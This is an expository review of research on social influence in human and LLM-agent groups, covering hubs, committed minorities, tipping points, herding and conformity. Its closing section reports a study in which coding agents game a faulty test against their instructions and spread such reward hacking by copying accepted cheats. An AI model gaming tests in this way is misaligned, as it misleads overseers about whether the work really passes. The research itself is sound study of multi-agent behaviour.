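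Hubs had an advantage on average, but it was of limited use for choosing whom to recruit, because Bakshy and colleagues couldn't reliably predict which particular user or link would start a large cascade. They recommended recruiting many potential influencers, so that luck would average out. The data also can't establish how much of the advantage came from having followers, since people may attract followers by posting things worth sharing.

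A large audience doesn't guarantee a long chain of sharing. Centola (2019), in *Influential Networks*, describes how news stories spread from accounts with over 100,000 followers. These accounts strongly influenced their own followers, but their influence fell steeply when those followers had to pass the stories on. To reach anyone else, a well-connected account depends on much less influential people. Uncertainty may weaken well-connected people further. Annenberg School for Communication's *Study Finds Surprising Source of Social Influence* reports work by Guilbeault and Centola in which influence moved towards people at the edges of a network as people became less certain about a new idea.

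### When the hub sets the group's estimate

A well-connected person who adds little to the spread of a product might still determine what a group believes. Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested this in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) with groups of 40 people who estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person made an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates, and revised twice. People earned more money for more accurate answers.

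In the decentralised groups, everyone had four contacts. In the centralised groups, one randomly chosen person was linked to the other 39, who were linked to nobody else. There were 13 groups of each kind, and eight control groups in which people could revise their estimates but saw no one else's. The table shows the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

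| Type of group | Estimation tasks | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 59 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, hub's first estimate pulls towards the truth | 30 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, hub's first estimate pulls away from the truth | 27 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 34 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Decentralised groups improved because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise less, which gave those estimates more weight. Becker (2018) reports in a dissertation that this tendency held even after allowing for how far each person's estimate was from the average they saw.

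Centralised groups did not reliably improve or get worse. In each group, 39 people saw only the hub's estimate and moved towards it. Suppose the right answer is 100, the hub says 120, and the others average 90. In the experiment, people typically gave their own estimate about 63 per cent of the weight in the first revision and 74 per cent in the second. With those weights, the group's average rises from 90.75 to about 103. The hub's estimate was less accurate than the group's average but still improved it, because the two erred in opposite directions. If the hub instead says 70, the average falls from 89.5 to about 81.

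The data closely matched this account. The gap between the hub's first estimate and the group's correlated at 0.92 with the change in the group's average. The hub pulled the group towards the truth in 30 tasks and away from it in 27, so the overall effect was close to zero. Choosing a better hub in advance would have been difficult, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another.

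The researchers assigned the central position at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that position alone can steer a group's opinion. But the conditions favoured the central person's influence, since the others had no other source of social information and knew nothing about that person's record. In real groups, someone may have become central because people found them reliable, or may lose their audience after a few bad estimates.

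In a later reanalysis, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combined four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised groups had lower errors when first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, but centralised groups did better when a few estimates were enormously too high.

Suppose a jar holds 500 sweets, 39 people guess 400, and one guesses 20,000. The plain average is 890. A randomly chosen hub will almost certainly be one of the 39. If the group's estimate then gives one-third weight to the hub's guess and two-thirds to the plain average, it falls to about 727. The hub needs no special knowledge to improve the estimate, because its guess dilutes the wild one. An organiser who could collect the guesses would do better by taking the median, which is 400.

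*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) reuses the data from Becker's centralised groups, but models only the people around the hub, because the 59 cases with a hub were too few to analyse separately. It adds little about how hubs respond to the people they influence. Becker and colleagues had found that hubs' average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78 standard deviations, so hubs learned from the people they were steering.

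### The conditions that favoured hubs

Hubs were most useful for starting a cascade when people could learn only from their contacts and large cascades were barely possible. Concentrating ties on hubs could increase the benefit of recruiting them if one contact was enough to persuade someone, but it could stop the spread if people needed several contacts to adopt before they would. Hubs had an advantage in speed only when there was almost no advertising.

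For hubs to influence a group's estimate, by contrast, the others had to rely on them for social information and move towards what they reported. Recruiting a hub may therefore do little to help a campaign manager spread a product, but controlling the one member whom all the others consult may shift a panel's estimate a great deal.

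## Minorities that never change their minds

The hubs in Becker's experiment learned from the people they influenced, but a committed agent keeps its position whatever it hears, even without evidence for that position. This gives it an advantage over better-informed agents, because it can influence others and never changes its own mind.

In an averaging model, this advantage eventually becomes total. The hub of the star network had an influence weight of a / (a + b), where b was the attention it gave to the leaves. If b is zero, the weight is 1, however small a is. The stubborn agent doesn't have to be a hub. Suppose one of ten reviewers insists on a score of 40, while the other nine start at an average of 70. Each of the nine gives the stubborn reviewer 1 per cent of its attention and divides the rest equally among the nine. The distance between their average and 40 then shrinks by 1 per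 cent in every round. Their average reaches 55 after 69 rounds and 41 after about 340, even if all nine began with excellent evidence for 70.

If a second stubborn reviewer insists on 80 and gets equal attention, the others settle at 60 and the group never agrees. But a lone stubborn agent always brings the others to its view, so a minority in this model needs no minimum size to succeed. A minimum appears when agents must choose between distinct options.

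### Why a critical fraction appears

The standard model is the naming game, in which pairs of agents meet and try to use the same word for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two words, A and B. Each agent keeps a list containing A, B or both, and each meeting has three steps:

1. A randomly chosen speaker picks a word from its list at random and says it to a randomly chosen listener.
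2. If the listener's list contains that word, both agents delete the other word.
3. If it doesn't, the listener adds the word to its list.

Committed agents take part as usual, but their lists always contain only A. Everyone else starts with only B.

An ordinary agent who hears A for the first time then knows both words. If it next hears B, it goes back to B alone. If it hears A again, or says A to someone who knows A, it drops B. While nearly everyone uses B, going back to B is much more likely. But two agents who each know both words can also convert each other to A, and once enough agents know both, these meetings become common and conversions lead to more conversions.

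Xie and colleagues wrote equations for this process in a very large population where anyone can meet anyone. Let p be the committed share and a the share of all agents, committed or converted, who know only A. The shares stop changing short of full adoption when

p = (a − 3a² + a³) / (1 − a/2).

As a increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of about 0.098 at a = 0.19 and then falls. The population therefore settles with B still in use if p is below 9.8 per cent, but keeps changing until everyone uses A if p is higher. The table gives shares of the whole population.

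| Committed to A | Know only B | Know both | Converted to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 74.1% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 9.8% (the critical fraction) | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Just below the critical fraction, two thirds of the population still know only B, so an observer would have little warning of the collapse.

In a finite population, even a tiny committed minority eventually converts everyone else, because universal use of A is the only state the population can never leave. When the minority is below the critical fraction, however, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares the waiting time. Above the critical fraction, doubling the population adds only a fixed amount of time.

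### Why theorists disagree about the number

The 10 per cent figure depends on agents who change easily. Hearing A once is enough for them to start considering it, and a single match can make them forget B. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) uses a more cautious rule, in which agents say whichever word they have heard most often in their last M meetings as a listener.

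If agents remember their last 12 meetings and 20 per cent of agents are committed to a new word, the others hear it about one time in five. The chance that it makes up more than half of the last 12 words an agent has heard is about 0.4 per cent. If agents choose at random when the two words are tied, the chance that an agent uses the new word is a little over 1 per cent. The few who adopt it make it slightly more common, but it stops spreading with less than 2 per cent of the others using it. With 25 per cent committed, it keeps spreading. The *Supplementary Materials* (2018) to the paper put the tipping point at 24.2 per cent for this memory length. The tipping point is above 10 per cent even if agents remember only four meetings, and it reaches 40 per cent if they remember 100.

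Preferences also matter: if agents gain twice as much from matching on the new word as on the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent is enough to establish it. How actively the minority communicates can matter more. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a committed minority of very communicative people could be about a tenth the size of a randomly selected one with the same effect. Partisan divisions in the population made it harder for the minority to change the consensus.

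Across models, the critical fraction ranges from about 10 to 40 per cent. Observers of real societies have proposed a wider range, from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to between 30 and 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. These figures needn't conflict, since the models predict that the critical fraction will vary with memory, preferences and activity. For the same reason, a percentage found in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

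### Tipping points in groups of people

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the experimenters paired people at random, and each person typed a name for the face. Partners each earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was.

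Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters' confederates then all began entering a different name, such as "Mary", and continued to the end. Participants had no way to tell the confederates from anyone else.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, a majority adopted it. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent and the smallest to succeed was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

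Because the experimenters set the size of each minority, this is good evidence that tipping points exist. It is weaker evidence about where they lie, since there were only ten groups and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. The groups also played for only about 45 rounds on average, and over periods that short, the model of Centola and colleagues predicts a blurred boundary between 20 and 30 per cent. Centola and colleagues warned against treating 25 per cent as universal.

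Later experiments support that warning. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites 2021 experiments by James Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point and harmful norms often persisted. In a 2022 experiment by Sönke Ehret and colleagues, groups moved quickly to a new norm when the options had neutral labels, but stayed in costly disagreement when partisan political images replaced the labels. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from what the options meant to people. People can abandon a made-up name for a stranger's face about as easily as any convention.

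### Conventions among LLM agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play the naming game. They used four models released in 2023 and 2024, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. Whenever two agents met, each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers gave each agent a description of its last five meetings and asked it for the choice that would maximise its points. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so the agents had no instruction to seek general agreement.

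Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, though all should have been equally likely to win. This sometimes happened even when agents with empty memories had no preference. For example, when Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, Q and M, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, which is within the range of chance. They almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. By the third move, they were choosing M 56 per cent of the time.

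The preference came from how the model responded to its history. An agent chose M 85 per cent of the time after playing M against Q and then Q against M, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time after the mirror-image history. Agents then met and matched on M more often, and eventually all used it. Testing a single agent on its first move would have missed this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to switch the population ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2. That was a single agent in the Llama 3 populations of 48, and 16 agents, a majority, in the Llama 2 populations of 24.

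Not all of this range reflects differences between models. Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and their runs had a different time limit. The direction of the change also matters, because a population gives up a letter more easily if it already leans towards the other one. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data might have included descriptions of such games, and that the models might be reproducing the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model following a memorised script should keep to an established convention, whereas these populations abandoned theirs when enough agents pushed for another. When asked, the models also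 answered that they were playing against one partner. The reply makes it unlikely that the populations were following a script for the whole experiment. Training may still explain why the models repeat successful choices, but the tipping would be real either way.

### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found a way to study much larger populations. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. They tabulated the probability that a model would choose each word after each history, then ran the simulations from these tables instead of querying the model for every choice.

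In small groups, the first few matches could decide which word won, much as the first few verdicts can decide a cascade. In larger groups, these chance effects averaged out and one word became increasingly likely to win. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and 100 per cent at the largest. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

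The group's choice could also be the opposite of its members' initial preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". An operator who tests one agent, or even a small team, may therefore wrongly predict what a large population will choose.

Passaro and colleagues used the same tables to measure critical fractions in populations of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone. Using one method for all four models makes the models easier to compare. The table gives medians over the word pairs, leaving out cases where the established word collapsed by itself.

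| Model | To overturn the word the population favours | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

For Llama 3.1, the direction of the change matters far more than the choice of model does. Phi-4 hardly shows the effect.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested other models in groups of 24, with committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. Seven models tipped, at 20, 30 or 40 per cent, and two did not tip even at 40. None of the tipping points fell within the range of 21 to 25 per cent found in people, but if the experiment tested only multiples of 10, a model recorded as tipping at 30 per cent could have tipped at 25.

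Bin Tareaf also found that conventions formed mainly because copies of a model already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list, so a shared order can't explain their results.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Their critical fractions differ so much that they are little help in predicting the critical fraction for a newer model.

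### Reaching a convention through a third one

Most of these measurements used two options. With more options, a committed group may not need to overturn a convention directly. Suppose an established word B gives way to A only when 40 per cent of agents are committed to A, but B gives way to C at 10 per cent, and C gives way to A at 15. A group of 15 per cent could promote C until everyone used it and then promote A. Its members would change position once, as planned, but nothing they heard would influence them.

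Flint and colleagues named this "indirect tipping" in 2026. Passaro and colleagues note that such routes change what an attack requires, so a threshold measured with two words may not show how secure a convention is when other words are available.

### Conventions and facts

None of these experiments required anyone to believe a falsehood. The face had no correct name, and a participant who switched to "Mary" had correctly learned that many partners were typing "Mary". The LLM agents were also choosing between equally good letters. A tipping point of 25 per cent for names therefore doesn't show that the same share of agents could convince a group that an unsound report is sound.

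Commitment works differently when there is a right answer. In the earlier example of a queue of reviewers with an accuracy of 0.7, the first reviewer might approve everything, even though the report is unsound. If the others take it for an ordinary reviewer, they end up in a wrong cascade 74 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. One committed reviewer in first place is enough to cause this increase, however long the queue is, but one in seventh place would rarely matter because 99 per cent of queues would already be in a cascade.

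Exposing a committed minority helps protect a factual judgment but does little to protect a convention. If the other reviewers know that the first one approves everything, they can ignore it. But in the naming game, an agent who knows that a quarter of its partners will always say A still loses points whenever it says B to them, and it can't change their minds.

In the averaging model, one stubborn agent can make all the others accept a false number, but only because they never consider why a neighbour's number hasn't changed.

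Rewarding agreement can blur the distinction between a convention and a belief. If a company scores its reviewers on how often they match one another, their verdict becomes partly a convention, and a committed minority might change it without changing what any reviewer would conclude alone. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that AI agents can adopt wrong answers under pressure, but from a majority rather than a minority. To test a minority's power over beliefs, an experimenter would have to give the agents evidence about a question with a known answer, have a few committed agents insist on a wrong one, and offer no reward for agreement.

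## Whether AI agents herd on what earlier agents did

In the naming games, neither word was better than the other, so the LLM agents had nothing to judge. Copying can mislead an agent only if it would have chosen better alone. To find out whether this happens, an experimenter has to measure what agents choose before and after they see others' choices.

### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In their online "Music Lab", 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

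Two experiments used 48 songs and divided participants into nine separate "worlds". In one world, participants learned nothing about other people's choices, so their downloads measured each song's own appeal. In the other eight, they saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the researchers could observe eight separate histories of the same market. The first experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them by number of downloads.

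Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ordered list strengthened both effects. The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a follow-up with 12,207 participants and showed some of them false counts that reversed the true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

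### Thirteen populations of LLM agents

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the Music Lab for LLM agents, using the chain of song recommendations described at the start. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, so that copies of the same model might choose differently.

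Each of the 13 models had 17 worlds. One was an independent world of 1,440 agents. Eight "weak-influence" worlds of 720 agents listed the titles in random order, with the number of recommendations beside each. Eight "strong-influence" worlds, also of 720 agents, listed the titles from most to least recommended. Agents acted one at a time and exchanged no messages.

With every model, visible counts moved recommendations away from the agents' independent choices. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if each song has the same share of recommendations with and without visible counts, and grows as the shares move apart. The average for the models was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the gap. If two songs each start with half of the recommendations, a shift to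 80–20 has nearly ten times the divergence of a shift to 60–40, but moves only three times as many recommendations.

Parallel worlds also ended up further apart with AI agents than with people. Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and their outcomes were only a little less predictable than people's. The other eight models' outcomes were more than twice as unpredictable as people's.

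To measure how much early agents influenced later ones, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. The table compares this correlation with how well a song's share in the independent world predicted its share in the worlds with counts. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Population | Influence | Prediction from independent appeal | Prediction from the first 30 |
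|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

A high figure in the last column could come from shared taste rather than copying. If all the agents like the same few songs, the first 30 will resemble the rest even if nobody looks at the counts, and in the independent worlds LLM agents did agree on favourites more than people did. But shared taste should show up at least as clearly in an independent world of 1,440 agents. When the first 30 predict later popularity better than independent appeal does, the most likely reason is that later agents followed them. The first 30 predicted better for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case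 was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal hardly predicted it (0.118).

People tended to correct accidents in early downloads. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, downloads in the second half matched independent appeal more closely than downloads in the first half. In LLM worlds, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The match might still have improved in longer runs.

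Reasoning models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, four of the five diverged less than any of the other eight models, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak. The reasoning models scored nearly three times as high on that index as the others, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from that of general ability with only 13 models. The reasoning models still considered the counts, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every reasoning log.

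### Why the human figures are a rough benchmark

The agents read lyrics instead of hearing songs, and the lyrics were to different songs from the ones people heard. Each agent had to pick exactly four songs, whereas people could sample as many as they liked. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment on people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

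The tasks also differed in that people downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents decided whether to recommend songs to others. This may matter because what other people liked is arguably better evidence for a recommendation than for a personal choice.

The agents also had to choose their four songs before reading any lyrics, when they could see only a title and a count for each song. The count was therefore nearly the only evidence of quality. A song that no agent selected could not gain recommendations, however good it was, so popularity could build on itself even if every agent judged the lyrics by its own taste. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained.

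List position probably biases the comparison between people and LLM agents in the opposite direction. People strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most models did not. Some of the apparent herding by people under strong influence may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top. If so, the true gap between people and LLM agents is wider than the measured one. None of these problems affects the comparisons between models, which all had the same songs and instructions.

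### A trading experiment in which agents did not herd

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), found almost the opposite in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used LLM agents to repeat a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The agents ran on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

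In one version, everyone knows that the traders have signals, and the price adjusts after each trade to reflect what the trade reveals. After one purchase the price is 70. The next trader should value the asset at 84 and buy if its own signal is favourable, or value it at 50 and sell if it is not. Because the price already reflects the evidence from earlier trades, traders always do best to follow their own signals, and perfect reasoners never start a cascade.

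In another version, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether anyone has information, and adjusts the price slowly. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. A trader with a signal knows that the earlier traders almost certainly had signals too. Even if its own signal is unfavourable, it should value the asset at about 69 and buy, so herding can be profitable.

The table gives figures from a revised version of the paper by Hansen and Lee (2026), which still used the same four models.

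| Decision | Price adjusts | Finance professionals | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | Fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal | Slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Bought, or sold, whatever the signal | Fully | 19% | 9% |
| Bought, or sold, whatever the signal | Slowly | 12% | 0% |

In Hansen and Lee's summary, cascades occurred in 0 to 9 per cent of the LLM agents' decisions, against about 20 per cent of people's. Even the 9 per cent wasn't herding, because the agents traded against the majority in all of those decisions. The professionals didn't herd much either. Cascades occurred in 19 per cent of their decisions, and Hansen and Lee estimate that only about a quarter of those followed the majority.

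The LLM agents avoided herding mainly because they ignored what earlier traders had done. In one round with slow price adjustment, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. An agent running on Claude 3.7 reasoned that its unfavourable signal gave the asset an expected value of 30, and chose to sell. That estimate was correct from the signal alone, but the earlier trades raised the expected value to about 83, so the agent should have bought. The agents took earlier trades or the market trend into account in only 10 to 24 per cent of their written explanations, depending on the version.

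A third version is closest to the binary cascade model. The price stays at 50, so a trader should follow the others once one side leads by two trades. Herding was the best choice in about a third of decisions, yet the LLM agents followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time. People in the urn experiments also favoured their own signals, but less strongly.

The agents could herd when told to. In the version with slow price adjustment, Hansen and Lee added a statement to the prompt whenever herding was the best choice. The agents then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units.

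An agent can therefore do worse by resisting the crowd. Hashemi and colleagues cite Hussain and Nielbo's 2026 comparison of 23 models, in which measures that helped models resist wrong peers generally also made them less receptive to correct ones.

### Following a visible majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested conformity without giving the agents any evidence. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "pro-UN" and "anti-UN" or "cats" and "dogs". In a group of 50, one randomly chosen agent at a time saw all the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. Agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinion.

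Almost every combination of model and opinion pair fitted one formula. Let m be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is

½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where β is the pull of the majority, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time, so the group tends to settle on A. But if 95 per cent of the group starts out supporting B, an agent chooses A only 4 per cent of the time, and the group stays with B. If h is 0.4, an agent chooses A 12 per cent of the time with the same starting split. This is more than the 5 per cent who already support A, so support for A grows until most of the group supports it. When β is 2, groups can get stuck on the option they like less if h is below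 about 0.27.

This can happen with more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. For example, evenly divided Gemma groups consistently settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but nearly all groups settled on "biological sex classification" when 90 per cent of their members supported it at the start. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups settled on renewable energy whatever the initial split.

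De Marzo and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time can't guarantee how a group will behave. The formula supports that conclusion, but the setting made it easy for the majority to prevail. The agents had no reasons to weigh and nothing at stake, and an agent without memory couldn't know that it was changing its mind. The researchers also turned reasoning off or to the minimum in models that had a setting for it, and models without reasoning herded most in the song experiment.

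AI agents also conform when the right answer is obvious. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. According to Dolan, the models answered every question correctly when alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt showed a group choosing the wrong line. They conformed more when the others were described as scientists or judges than when they were described as children or chatbots.

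### What could explain the difference

No experiment has varied all the features that differ between the song and trading studies, so any explanation of their different results is an inference. The most plausible explanation is that LLM agents rely on whichever evidence is easiest to turn into an answer. For the traders, the easiest evidence was their own signal. They knew its accuracy and could do one multiplication to get a value to compare with the price, whereas learning from the trades took several steps of reasoning about other traders. For the agents choosing songs, the easiest evidence was the recommendation count, since their own evidence was a title or a page of lyrics.

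One of Hansen and Lee's variations gives this some support. With slow price adjustment, they made red the favourable signal and green the unfavourable one, reversing the usual associations. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51 per cent, from 99 per cent with the usual colours. Half of the decisions that no longer followed the signal were plain errors, all by Claude 3.5, but Llama 3 also began to herd. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, behaved the same with either colour scheme.

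The accuracy of the signals may matter too. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private signal and the predictions of one to three advisers who were just as accurate, then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A perfect reasoner would give every source a weight of 1.

| Accuracy of each source | Task | Weight on own signal | Weight on each adviser |
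|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Legal case | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| 67% | Medical diagnosis | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 70% | Investment | 0.85 | 0.71 |

In the legal task, the models in effect treated an adviser as right 58 per cent of the time and their own signal as right 54 per cent of the time. In the investment task, the figures were 65 per cent for an adviser and 67 per cent for their own signal. These small differences can decide the outcome when one adviser contradicts the signal. In such cases, the models followed their own signal 40 per cent of the time in the legal task and 61 per cent in the investment task. Because the task changed along with the accuracy, something about legal cases could also explain the gap.

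Accuracy can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments. With the investment weights, two advisers who agree outweigh a contrary signal, but Hansen and Lee's traders, whose signals were just as accurate, almost never followed others. The models in the adviser experiment were told how accurate each adviser was, while the traders had to infer what each purchase or sale meant. To test whether this matters, the same models could do the trading task twice, the second time with a sentence stating how likely the higher value is given the earlier trades.

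*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gives another reason to think that herding depends on how a model learns what others chose. Earlier tests told the model how many others chose each answer. When the model instead had to infer the others' views from a round-table discussion, herding shrank, and in some set-ups it disappeared. The paper argues that explicit counts look so much like a classic psychology experiment that leading models recognise it and give the answers the researcher seems to expect. If so, tests that use counts are a poor guide to how agents behave in conversation, though they may still be a good guide to how agents behave in systems that display counts, such as recommendation sites.

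Researchers disagree about whether the others' identity matters. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* found no difference between human and AI advisers, and specialist labels had no detectable effect in the experiment on drug statements. But Bellina and colleagues found labels mattered, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to human experts than to other LLMs.

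Whether a task has a right answer does not by itself explain whether agents follow others. Both the traders and the models comparing lines had tasks with a right answer, but the traders ignored the others while the models comparing lines gave in to them.

The age of the models does not explain the contrast either. Hansen and Lee's four models date from early 2025 or before. If more capable models herd less, as they did in the song experiment, these older models should have herded more, yet they hardly herded at all. Their results may not hold for current models, but we cannot assume that newer models would herd more.

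More capable models also may not always herd less. Dolan describes an earlier study by De Marzo in which agents chose between two arbitrary letters. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always reached full agreement, while groups using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Perhaps more capable models follow the majority more consistently when they have no other information, and rely more on their own judgment when they have lyrics to read.

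*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) also reports stronger cascades in larger models. When agents assessed applications in sequence, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors. The paper presents this as evidence that agents passed the first decision along unchanged. But instances of one model that read the same application may agree without copying one another. Comparing this rate with the agreement among agents that can't see one another's decisions would show how much of it is due to influence.

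### One accepted cheat

LLM agents can also copy conduct that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. They could still cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever the faulty test ran. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

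Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

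Changing the label on an earlier cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one comparison, 96 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

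Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the other agents.

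The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. Only six agents per network, about 3 per cent, could see its code in the first round, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. A separate experiment may explain why. In it, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem broke the rule. If the comparison of 44 and 2 per cent pools the two problems, part of the gap comes from the problem rather than the neighbours.

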